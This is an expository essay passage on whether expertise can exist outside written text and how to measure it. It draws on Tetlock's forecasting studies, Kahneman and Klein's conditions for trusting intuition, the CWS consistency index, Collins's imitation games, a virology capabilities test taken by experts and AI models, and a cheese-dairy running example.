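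To find out whether experience has taught people anything, we need to compare them with people who lack it, as Goldberg did with the secretaries. Comparing them with a formula isn't enough, because people can lose to a formula and still know a great deal, as a chess grandmaster does when he loses to a computer. In medical diagnosis, even the comparison with formulas can mislead. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the differences between rules and doctors probably come from different thresholds. A doctor who misses fewer sick patients by treating every doubtful case will also treat more healthy ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

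### Forecasting politics

The largest test of confident experts is in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about 20 years, Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, both within their specialism and outside it. They made 82,361 predictions, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. About 15 per cent of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened.

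Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts forecast better than undergraduates, although they are usually described as hopeless. Specialists who had studied a field for years did about as well as people from other fields who knew it mostly from newspapers. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than both groups. Tetlock concluded that beyond a minimum, expertise "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence" (quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, 2006).

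Extra knowledge can even make forecasts worse. Yates, McDaniel and Brown had finance students forecast companies' share prices and earnings, and the less advanced students were somewhat more accurate. The more advanced students seem to have reacted to information that had little to do with later prices and earnings. None of them were professional investors, but the result suggests how someone could learn a lot about companies without getting better at predicting share prices.

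### Chess masters and fire commanders

In chess, by contrast, research has found that experience improves judgement. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly noticed the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. His advantage evidently came from having learned the patterns that occur in games, rather than from being born with a better memory. Chase and Simon estimated that masters recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 of these patterns.

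Only three people took part in that experiment, but researchers have since found the same large advantage many times. Chess also has an unusually good measure of skill, because players' ratings depend on their wins and losses rather than on their own opinion of their intuitions.

The evidence about fire commanders is weaker. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1985) reports interviews with 26 commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult fire from beginning to end, and the interviewer then went back over the decisions, 156 in all. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare two options each time, but found signs of this in fewer than 12 per cent of the decisions. In more than 80 per cent, the commander recognised the fire as a familiar type and thought at once of something that usually works. He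 then imagined doing it, adjusted the plan if he foresaw a problem, and considered another plan only if that failed.

This account relies on the commanders' memories, though most of the fires had happened less than a year earlier. The researchers tried riding along to fires, but serious ones were too rare to make this worthwhile. Commanders seldom thought of themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers often had to infer the alternatives. They took sensible precautions, such as asking about deliberate comparisons first to avoid leading commanders towards talking about intuition. They also described introspection as a rich source of hypotheses rather than direct access to how people think.

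A bigger problem is that the study didn't score the decisions. A commander who wrongly recognised a fire as a familiar type would still count towards the 80 per cent. The interviews are fairly good evidence of how experienced commanders decide, but very little evidence of how often they are right. To find that out, somebody would have to compare their decisions with those of novices or with how the fire developed. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) tested part of the theory more directly in sport. They stopped films of handball matches and asked players what they would do next. The players' first ideas were usually better than their later ones.

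Nurses in neonatal intensive care are a more useful case, because their intuitions led to something other people could check. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses who seemed to recognise life-threatening infections in premature babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. By asking about particular babies, the researchers drew up a list of signs, some not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training programme.

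The nurses therefore held beliefs about infection that no textbook contained, and the researchers could write them down. It is less clear whether all these beliefs were knowledge. Nurses are likely to remember the times they were right, and agreement between two hospitals doesn't show how often each sign appears in a healthy baby.

### Two conditions

Kahneman spent his career finding fault with the expert intuitions that Klein admired. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt confident that he knew how well the man would do. Figures from the training school showed that these assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

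The two men spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein start from Simon's idea that intuition is recognition: something in the situation reminds the expert of information stored in memory, and that information gives the answer. They conclude that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular, so that there are cues which reliably go with what happens next.
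2. The person has had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

The second condition fails if feedback is misleading, even if it is prompt. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His record would have looked superb, but his predictions came true because he was infecting people.

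The person's confidence is not one of the conditions. Kahneman and Klein think that people cannot reliably tell whether their own intuitions come from skill, and that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. In their later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler also treat confidence as only modestly related to performance.

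Like reliabilists, Kahneman and Klein judge an intuition by what produced it, but their conditions can be useful even when there is no record of the person's successes. They also write that it must be possible in principle to specify the cues behind a skilled intuition, even if the expert doesn't know what they are. If so, no skilled intuition responds to a cue that can't be described, though a reader might need practice before she could perceive a cue she has read about.

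### Four occupations

The conditions are easier to apply to one particular judgement than to a whole job.

| Judgement | Are there regular cues? | Is the feedback prompt and clear? | How much trust does the intuition deserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire commander senses that a house is about to collapse | Yes, since buildings usually show signs of weakening | Yes, for types of building she has often seen burn | A good deal, but less in an unfamiliar skyscraper |
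| A trader feels that a share will rise | Hardly any, since the price already reflects what people know | Prompt, but mostly a matter of luck | Almost none |
| An auditor senses that a manager is honest | Probably some | No, because successful fraud looks like honesty | Not much without further checks |
| An admissions officer feels that an applicant will do well | Weak ones | Slow, and there is none about applicants she rejected | Less than a simple formula |

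The trader gets feedback every day and can practise as much as he likes, but if there is nothing to learn, thirty years of practice will only make him feel experienced. The auditor, by contrast, may well have signs of fraud to learn, but she rarely discovers which of the managers she trusted were cheating.

An earlier review had sorted whole occupations in a similar way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different fields. Those who were impressed had mostly looked at fields such as physics, and those who were not had looked at fields such as clinical psychology. His lists, as Kahneman and Klein give them, are:

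| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

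Most of the people in the second column have to predict what human beings will do, while many in the first judge things that don't change as they examine them. Shanteau also mentioned predictability and feedback. The lists are a good guide to where to be suspicious, but they don't show that every grain inspector is an expert or that no psychiatrist is. Researchers also measured performance differently in different fields. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers like Klein usually compare experts with their colleagues, whereas researchers like Kahneman compare them with the best available formula. A clinician could be better than any novice and still do worse than the formula.

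Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals belong in the third column. They call this "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Fractionated expertise is a common source of overconfidence, since someone who is rightly confident at one task may feel equally confident at a related task she has never had a chance to learn.

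This problem can affect the cheesemaker too. When she judges that the curd is ready, she relies on its feel, and she sees within minutes whether it cuts cleanly. Both conditions hold, and after thirty years she has probably learned the cues. When she predicts which wheels will taste best after 18 months in the cellar, the feedback comes so late that she may not remember what she felt that day. She could fix that by marking the wheels. Her years of making cheese are no reason to trust her views about next year's milk price.

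### Have the conditions held up?

Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of Expert Performance Compared Across Professional Domains*, also use task characteristics to explain why some professions are more skilled than others. But most of the support for this view comes from sorting successes and failures that researchers already knew about. That makes it easy to argue in a circle, by inferring from experts' failures that their environment is irregular and then using the irregularity to explain the failures.

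Sometimes there is independent evidence about whether useful cues exist. If a formula predicts well where people don't, there are cues and the people have failed to learn or use them. For share prices, there is a general argument that any cue would stop working once investors knew about it. If neither people nor formulas predict well, it is hard to tell whether there are no cues or nobody has found them yet.

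Kahneman and Klein seem to have been too quick to conclude from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that later forecasting tournaments, sponsored by the American intelligence community, put those results in a new light because they suggested that people can spot forecasting talent and develop it. Those tournaments mostly asked about events within the next year or so, so they don't refute the long-term claim. But Tetlock and three colleagues (2023) went back to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders.

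The specialists' advantage in 25-year forecasts supports deciding question by question whether to trust experts, as the idea of fractionated expertise suggests. It is harder to reconcile with the need for prompt feedback, since nobody can practise 25-year forecasts. The specialists may have been reasoning from facts, such as which governments were building enrichment plants. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, so they don't rule out an advantage gained this way. If so, however, the advantage is poor evidence of unwritten knowledge, because a generalist could have read the same facts.

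Some researchers in Klein's tradition now go further and define expertise as knowledge that is hard to put into words. Peterson (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, argues that if this knowledge were easy to articulate, people could follow a checklist and wouldn't need experts. He acknowledges that other schools disagree and that the science isn't settled. He is right that people don't need an expert when an easy checklist would do, but it doesn't follow that expertise consists of tacit knowledge. For example, a mathematician can write out every step of a proof that few others could have found.

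In *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail*, Grawitch agrees that trusting experts' predictions is usually a losing bet, but thinks this is weak evidence against expertise in general. A historian who can't predict revolutions may still be the best person to ask about past ones. That is fair, as long as nobody treats her knowledge of the past as a reason to believe her forecasts.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

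Klein and his colleagues had a reply to the sceptical experiments from the start, complaining in their fire report that researchers usually studied college students doing unfamiliar problems, with plenty of time and nothing at stake. A commander at a fire has seconds to decide, knows the setting well and may get somebody killed. Contributors to Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), *Decision Making in Action*, extended the argument and held that classical decision theory was the wrong standard for most human decisions. On this view, an experiment without the smells, the noise and the chance to walk round the building lacks the information the expert relies on.

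The complaint is fair for Goldberg's study of drawings, because a clinician would normally meet the patient and may notice things in conversation that no drawing contains. But most of the evidence for formulas came from real patients and students and what happened to them, and Tetlock asked about real events. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their skill depended on meeting people.

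An expert's objection to a test is most useful when it leads to a better one. Suppose a psychologist says she can tell which patients will become violent, but only after talking to them. A researcher can let her hold her usual consultations, ask for her verdict after each one and wait to see which patients become violent. If she does badly and says that having to give a verdict spoiled her concentration, the researcher can ask her to tell a colleague over coffee instead. But if she has an excuse for every possible failure and can't describe any conditions in which she would expect to succeed, no result could count for or against her. She might still be right, but neither she nor anybody else could distinguish her ability from a mere idea that she has one.

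Such a test only requires the psychologist and Ines at the bottling plant to commit to a judgement before anyone knows the answer. They don't have to explain how they can tell, so asking for the test doesn't bring back the writing requirement.

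## How can expertise be measured when part of it is in no text?

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, regular cues and good feedback, can show that someone had a chance to learn, but not whether she did. To find out, we have to measure what she can do. At the bottling plant, a good measure would rank Ines, who is nearly always right but can't explain how, above Victor, who explains himself very well but is right less often.

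A written examination would probably put Victor first. The skilled typists who could not fill in a blank keyboard would have failed a written test on typing. An examination fairly tests what people can write down, but Ines would get no marks for anything else she knows.

Employers often go by reputation and years of service instead. Neither requires Ines to explain anything, but both can give people credit for mere ideas. Visitors who take notes on Victor's heat theory will go home and praise him. Years of service can consist largely of what *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) calls "naïve practice", which is simply doing a job as it comes rather than practising to improve something in particular. The paper criticises a study that counted teachers as experts if they had more than ten years' experience, because the study had no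 objective measure of how well they taught.

Hours of practice predict performance better than years in the job do, but still only loosely. Researchers usually report how much of the variance in performance a measure "explains". Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and using a measure that explains 20 per cent of it reduces the variance of prediction errors by 20 per cent. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2014) combined 88 studies and found that practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in games, 21 per cent in music and less than 1 per cent in the professions. Ericsson and Harwell object that many of these studies counted competitions and general experience as practice, or lacked a proper measure of performance. In the studies they accept, practice explained 29 per cent, so ranking people by hours alone would still often put them in the wrong order.

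### The same problem for everybody

Ericsson thought researchers should look for expertise in performance that is reliably better than other people's. According to *Uncovering mechanisms in video game research*, the first step in his method is to show that some people consistently do better than others on a standard task that represents the field. A whole game is not ideal, because the players' first few moves lead them into different situations, which makes their final scores hard to compare. So the researcher picks several situations and asks everyone what they would do next.

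The model for measuring such expertise is de Groot's work on chess, in which players of different strengths chose a move in the same difficult positions. *The Grounded Expertise Components Approach* describes similar tasks for other games. In one, cryptic crossword solvers worked on 30 separate clues without a grid or letters from crossing answers.

This method works when somebody can establish the right answer. Chess players can analyse a position until they know which move is best, and mechanics can open a machine to see what is wrong. The bottling plant could fit 20 machines with parts that are worn in known ways, let Ines and Victor examine each machine, and count how many each of them diagnoses correctly. Ines would get full credit for whatever she can hear or feel, even if she can't put it into words.

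A task can still leave out part of the job. Asking Ines which part is failing tells her that something is wrong, but she may be most useful when she notices a bad machine as she walks past. The crossword solvers' task likewise left out the skill of using a half-filled grid. The plant could also test whether Ines notices faults as she walks past the machines, without telling her which ones have them.

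Even a perfect task of this kind measures how good people are, but not how much of their expertise is unwritten. Two chess players who find the best move get the same mark, even if one learned everything from books and the other never opened one.

### Judges without an answer key

Nobody has an answer key for a film review or a magistrate's sentence. For such work, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, explain that a good judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes round again. The index combines the two:

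CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

If each judge rates k cases r times, we can calculate these as:

discrimination = r × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(rating − case average)² / (k × (r − 1))

Suppose Marta and Owen grade young cheeses by how good they expect each one to be after 18 months in the cellar. Each marks four wheels out of 20, then marks them again the next day without knowing which is which.

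| | Marta's two marks | Owen's two marks |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel A | 4, 6 | 6, 10 |
| Wheel B | 7, 9 | 10, 6 |
| Wheel C | 10, 12 | 9, 13 |
| Wheel D | 13, 15 | 13, 9 |

Marta's averages for the four wheels are 5, 8, 11 and 14, and her overall average is 9.5. Her discrimination is 2 × (4.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 4.5²) / 3 = 30. Each of her eight marks is one point away from its wheel's average, so her inconsistency is 8 × 1² / 4 = 2. Her CWS is 30 / 2 = 15.

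Owen's averages are 8, 8, 11 and 11, which gives a discrimination of 2 × (4 × 1.5²) / 3 = 6. His marks are each two points from the wheel's average, so his inconsistency is 8 × 2² / 4 = 8, and his CWS is 6 / 8 = 0.75. Someone who marked at random would typically score about 1, so there is no sign that Owen can tell the wheels apart.

Suppose another grader, Pia, believes that small wheels mature best. She judges their size by eye and gives Marta's marks in reverse order: 13 and 15 to wheel A, 10 and 12 to B, 7 and 9 to C, and 4 and 6 to D. Her CWS is also 15, even if the cheeses turn out exactly as Marta expected and Pia's ranking is completely backwards. If Pia weighed the wheels instead, she would give each wheel the same mark on both days, so her inconsistency would be zero and her ratio infinite.

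Weiss and colleagues call a high CWS "necessary but not sufficient" for doing a task well, and accept that somebody who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can still score highly. They tested the index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The correlation between the participants' rankings by CWS and by accuracy was 0.46 for the sums and 0.68 for the putting.

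The correlations are moderate and the groups were small, but the index used no information about the right answers. For the golfers, it used only how far the ball travelled. A golfer who always hit the ball harder at the nearer targets would also have scored well, though presumably none did this.

The researchers also ranked people by how close they came to the group's average answer, and this ranking matched accuracy more closely (0.70 for the sums and 0.89 for the putting). So agreement with colleagues may be a better guide than consistency when most of the group is competent. But it can't detect a mistake that everybody shares. For example, if everyone else at the dairy believed in small wheels, Marta would look like the bad grader.

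The index has also failed to separate people who ought to differ. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flying experience. Pilots may judge these risks no better than geography students do, or the geography students may have been consistent about the wrong things. The index can't distinguish these explanations, so it is more useful for identifying people like Owen than for certifying people like Marta.

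### Putting know-how into questions

Some psychologists have tried to write better examinations. In *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits*, Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg (1985) wanted to measure what people learn at work without being taught. Their tacit-knowledge inventories describe a situation at work and list possible responses, which the test-taker rates. A version for dairies might describe a vat that is setting slowly an hour before the tanker arrives, and the test-taker would rate how sensible it would be to warm the milk, wait, or ring the farmer. People score well if their ratings resemble those of a group of experts.

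An inventory therefore depends on choosing the right experts. If successful managers share a superstition about when to ask for a budget, a newcomer who shares it will score higher. A researcher who chose the experts by reputation would be measuring how well people have absorbed the opinions of reputable people.

Sternberg and his colleagues also used the inventories to support a larger claim, that practical intelligence is distinct from the general intelligence that IQ tests measure and predicts success at least as well. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, Linda Gottfredson (2003) objected that the evidence came from a small number of studies, often of highly selected people such as Yale students. When everybody in a group has a high IQ, their IQ scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. We would therefore expect a weak correlation between IQ and an inventory,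 even if people with higher IQs generally do better on the inventories.

This is a serious objection to the claim about intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that an inventory measures what people have learned at work, since that could be true even if clever people learn it faster.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed a more recent test, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025). It covers practical troubleshooting in virology experiments, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). AI developers use it to find out how much their models know about such work. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the latest version has 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and people get the mark only if they select every correct statement and no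 incorrect ones.

Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the questions without images, but they may have known a good deal more than this suggests, because a question counted as correct only if they judged every statement in it correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time would get a question with seven statements completely right only about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), assuming the mistakes are independent.

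AI models now do much better. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61 per cent on the original test, against 21.6 per cent for experts. It did equally well on an updated version that makes shortcuts harder. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer.

A written test can measure knowledge that was unrecorded until somebody wrote the test. Once a virologist writes down a question and its answer, that piece of knowledge is recorded, but the question can still show whether other people already had it. A written test can't measure knowledge that is impossible to record, because nobody could write the answer key.

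The models' scores also cast doubt on how much of this knowledge was unrecorded. A language model learns mainly from documents and has never done laboratory work. If it gets most of the questions right, probably the answers were already in some document, the model could work them out from other documents, or experts had written similar answers for its training. In each case the answers could be recorded, though they may still have been hard for a virologist to find.

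Knowing the answers also differs from being able to do the work. Reflection AI notes that the test does not directly assess whether someone can carry out an experiment. In the randomised laboratory trial, novices got no clear benefit from being able to ask models for help.

### Talking like a physicist

A conversation might expose somebody who has only read about a job better than a written exam would, because the examiner can follow up on the answers. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans test this with an "imitation game", modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge questions a practitioner and somebody pretending to be one, and tries to tell from their answers which is which.

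In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) use the game to study "interactional expertise", the ability to understand and discuss a specialism, learned by talking to specialists without doing the work oneself. They contrast it with "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work.

Collins's best example was himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years going to almost all their meetings. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) admits that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus. But he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements, so he tested this. A physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine other physicists read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven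 could not decide which set was his, and two thought that Collins was the physicist.

The rules helped him. Collins and Evans report that the game excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also had to edit out obvious signs of each person's style. The judges could have caught him in a minute by asking him to solve one equation. The restrictions make sense for a test of understanding, but they removed the most obvious way to detect that he couldn't do the job.

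By 2015 Collins was spending less time with the physicists and suspected that his understanding had faded. He took a second test, with eight new questions, and this time other people answered them too. Markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average marks from two social scientists with no special knowledge of the field |
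|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three physicists and astronomers from other fields | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The physicists' marks suggest that Collins was not merely bluffing. Professional scientists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists did much worse than he did, and the best of them said that he had relied on seminars, papers and popular articles. The test needs expert markers, because everybody sounded about equally knowledgeable to the two social scientists who marked the answers.

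Collins also marked the answers himself, and he thought the physicists were wrong when asked why anybody would build a detector underground. After many inquiries, he found that his own explanation had been accepted ten years earlier, but that physicists in the field had since changed their minds. He had missed the change because he was not talking with them regularly.

The trials are small and concern one unusually dedicated man, but they show that somebody can discuss a field at nearly a specialist's level without being able to practise it. An employer who hires by interview alone could therefore hire someone like Collins when she needs somebody who can build a detector.

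Collins and Evans suspect that better questions would not solve this problem. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe this, so they played imitation games with people who had been blind from an early age, expecting the hypothesis to fail, and were surprised when it did not. They accept that it is hard to prove or disprove, because someone who fails may have had too little conversation with practitioners, and someone who passes may also have learned in other ways.

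The Physics World review *Spot the physicist* raises the question of what it can mean to learn the language of an activity without being able to take part in it fully. Cycling gives a fairly clear answer. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) says that somebody who had heard enough talk about cycling could say everything a cyclist could, but would still have to practise before she could ride.

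The game also can't separate knowledge from mere ideas. Collins defines an expert as somebody who has become a member of a specialist group, whether or not the group is right, and he counts astrology as a field of expertise. A person who passed as an astrologer would have shown that she understands astrologers, but not that anybody can read the future in the stars. Similarly, if the cheesemaker's colleagues can't tell an impostor's answers from hers, that doesn't help the sceptic decide whether any of them are right about the evening milk.

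### Counting the attempts

People who can't describe a skill can often say how long it took them to learn it. After watching the sapphire measurements, Collins proposed that scientists report how many attempts a result took them the first time and how many it takes them now. This is a "second order measure of skill", an idea he had developed earlier with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone.

He suggested wording for a journal article in which a group reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, each lasting about a day. Most new samples now need about seven two-hour runs, with a range from one to 13. The total running time has therefore fallen from about 165 days to about 14 hours.

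A reader would learn from this that the measurement remains difficult even for people who have mastered it. Collins compares the measurement with golf, in which good players still miss, and contrasts it with cycling, which people seldom find difficult once they have learned it. The report takes only a few lines, and nobody has to explain what the skill consists of.

The figures don't show why the work became easier. A fall from 165 runs to seven could come from better judgement, a better clamp or better crystals. Even if judgement explains all of it, the group may have written down everything it learned, and then a newcomer with the instructions might also need only about seven runs. It would therefore be useful to count the runs that newcomers need with the instructions as well.

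Scientists would also have to report their failures honestly. Collins concedes that admitting so much difficulty would look like weakness under present conventions. The cheesemaker may risk less by reporting how many vats she spoiled in her first year.

### What the written test leaves unexplained

None of these measures quantifies unwritten expertise. One could try to estimate it by measuring performance, seeing how much of that performance a written test explains, and attributing some of the rest to knowledge that is in no text. This can be called the residual method.

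Suppose a company scores the cheese that 200 apprentices make, and also gives them a thorough written test on its manual. The test scores explain 30 per cent of the variance in the quality of the cheese. The company then adds the number of hours that each apprentice has practised beside an experienced cheesemaker:

- written test alone: 30 per cent
- written test and supervised practice: 45 per cent
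- difference: 45 − 30 = 15 percentage points

The company might conclude that the 15 points come from knowledge that apprentices can get from the cheesemaker but not from the manual. The remaining 55 per cent could be due to anything, including the milk.

But an unreliable test could produce the same difference even if there were no unwritten knowledge. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck on the day. Suppose the reliability is 0.5 and knowledge of the manual explains 60 per cent of the variance in the cheese. The test will then explain only 0.5 × 60 = 30 per cent. Suppose also that supervision teaches apprentices only what is in the manual. Their hours of supervision will still improve the prediction, because they give further evidence of how well each apprentice knows the manual, which the test measures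 imperfectly. If the correlation between hours and knowledge of the manual is 0.82, adding the hours raises the share explained from 30 to 45 per cent.

This explanation works only if the test is unreliable and supervision is very closely correlated with knowledge of the manual. If the test still explained 30 per cent of the variance but had a reliability of 0.8, and that correlation was 0.6, the hours would add less than one percentage point. The company should therefore measure its test's reliability, for instance by giving two versions to the same apprentices. Correcting for unreliability can make a large difference. When Ericsson and Harwell did so, the share of variance that practice explained rose from 29 to 61 per cent.

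Talent could also produce the 15 points, because cheesemakers may prefer to spend their time with talented apprentices. Suppose supervision has no effect, and talent is unrelated to the test scores but explains 25 per cent of the variance in the cheese. If hours of supervision have a correlation of 0.77 with talent, they will still add 0.77² × 25 ≈ 15 points. The same calculation applies to motivation, since keen apprentices may volunteer for extra hours and also take more care over cleaning the vats.

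The company could control for talent and motivation by randomly choosing who gets more supervision. As in the documents-only test, the others should practise for just as long with only the manual.

The residual can also be too small. If the apprentices who study the manual hardest also ask the cheesemaker the most questions, the company will credit the written test with some of what she told them. The method also misses anything all the apprentices know, because it only explains differences between people. If every apprentice learns the same trick from her in the first week, the trick will add nothing to the 15 points, even if nobody could make the cheese without it.

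## What evidence would settle whether a field has unrecorded expertise?

Some writers infer unrecorded expertise from the success of institutions, without testing anyone. Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions work, compares this expertise to dark matter, which most physicists believe exists because many galaxies would fly apart if they held only the mass we can see. He argues that our institutions also "would fly apart if the knowledge we see were all there was", so there must be a great deal of knowledge we can't see. He divides this mainly into lost, proprietary and tacit knowledge.

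Physicists estimate a galaxy's unseen mass by calculating how much mass it needs to hold together and subtracting the mass they can see. We can't estimate a dairy's unwritten knowledge by subtracting what is in its manuals, because nobody can calculate how much knowledge it needs to stay in business. Burja's conclusion also covers more than unwritten knowledge. It is about what outsiders can't see, which can include trade secrets that a company has written down and locked away. He also counts private social networks and founders' long-term plans, which may well explain why an institution survives but are not expertise in its trade.

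### Other reasons for success

Physicists also had to consider whether their theory of gravity was wrong. Similarly, a dairy's success has at least four possible explanations besides hidden knowledge, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | What it means at the dairy | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | It has had a good run | Its results fall back towards the average after somebody picks it out as a success |
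| Capital | It has better vats, or a famous name | Another competent team does as well with the same vats and label |
| Selection | It gets the best milk, or similar dairies failed and nobody counts them | The advantage disappears when dairies draw their milk by lot, or when the count includes the failures |
| Slack | It could do much worse and still survive, because it has savings or no competitors | Nothing much happens when the cheesemaker takes three months off |
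| Unrecorded expertise | Somebody there knows how to make better cheese | The cheese gets worse when she leaves, and gets better at the dairy she moves to |

Luck and selection together can look like expertise. A commenter on Burja's essay asked whether one investment fund's success might be luck or fraud, and guessed that 20 years was too long for luck. If 10,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about ten of them would beat it ten years running by luck alone (10,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 10). A writer who studied only those ten could easily credit them all with hidden knowledge. The chance that any of the 10,000 would beat the market twenty years running is only about 1 per cent, so that record would be much harder to dismiss as luck. But it still wouldn't show that the fund's knowledge was unwritten.

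An industry's collapse can be ambiguous evidence of unrecorded expertise, because it may have caused the loss of knowledge or resulted from it. The publisher Stripe Press, introducing a series of films about craft, says glassmakers thrived on the Venetian island of Murano for five centuries, until Napoleon conquered Venice in 1797 and dismantled the guilds. The industry collapsed within a generation, and Stripe Press blames the loss of tacit knowledge. But the guild had also protected the glassmakers' trade, so the workshops may have run out of customers. The order of events would help to decide between these explanations. If workshops closed while their masters were still able to work, the collapse caused the loss of knowledge.

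Another of its examples is the decline of Swiss watchmaking in the 1970s, but a well-known rival explanation is that customers started buying cheap quartz watches. The Swiss still knew how to make mechanical ones, and the industry revived about a decade later.

### Four questions, in order

A researcher who can test people directly doesn't have to guess from an institution's fortunes. She can ask four questions about a particular task:

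1. Do some people reliably outperform others? She gives everyone the same task and materials, and scores the results without knowing whose they are. She compares experienced people with novices and with a simple rule.
2. Does the gap survive equal access to documents? She runs the documents-only test, giving competent outsiders everything written and plenty of time to practise.
3. Does contact with the experts close it? A similar group practises for just as long, but beside an expert.
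4. Does good elicitation close it? She interviews and films the experts, writes a better document, and tries it on new readers.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What she finds |
|---|---|
| No expertise | Experienced people do no better than novices or a simple rule |
| Written expertise | Experts do better than novices, but competent outsiders catch up by reading and practising |
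| Unrecorded but recordable | Readers of the existing documents fall short. People who work beside an expert catch up, and so do readers of the new document |
| Resistant to writing | People catch up only by working beside an expert, despite repeated attempts to write a better document |

The order matters because each question depends on the answer to the one before. It is pointless to ask whether a master's secret can be written down until somebody has shown that the master performs better than other people.

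In practice, the gap between an expert and a manual's readers will usually have several causes. Suppose the cheesemaker gets 90 good vats out of 100, readers of the old manual get 60, people who trained beside her get 85, and readers of a new manual get 80. Training beside her closes 25 points of the 30-point gap, and the new manual closes 20, so most of what the old manual lacked could be written down. The five points between the new manual and training beside her may reflect knowledge that is hard to write down, or the manual may need another draft. The last five points could come from talent or her thirty years of practice.

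Sometimes the result is inconclusive, because working beside the experts doesn't help either. The experts may depend on something they don't know about, as the original makers of FOGBANK did. A finding that expertise is "resistant to writing" is also always provisional, because somebody may later write a better document. The missing facts about the TEA laser would have looked resistant to writing until somebody noticed them. But one successful group of readers is enough to show that a document can teach the task to people like them.

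### Stradivari's secret

Antonio Stradivari made violins in Cremona, Italy, until his death in 1737. *A Comparison of Wood Density between Classical Cremonese and Modern Violins* (Stoel and Borman, 2008) reports a general consensus that no later maker has replicated the sound of violins like his. People often conclude that he died without passing on a secret. Such a secret would be lost expertise, but there is a loss to explain only if his violins sound better than the best new ones to people who don't know which is which.

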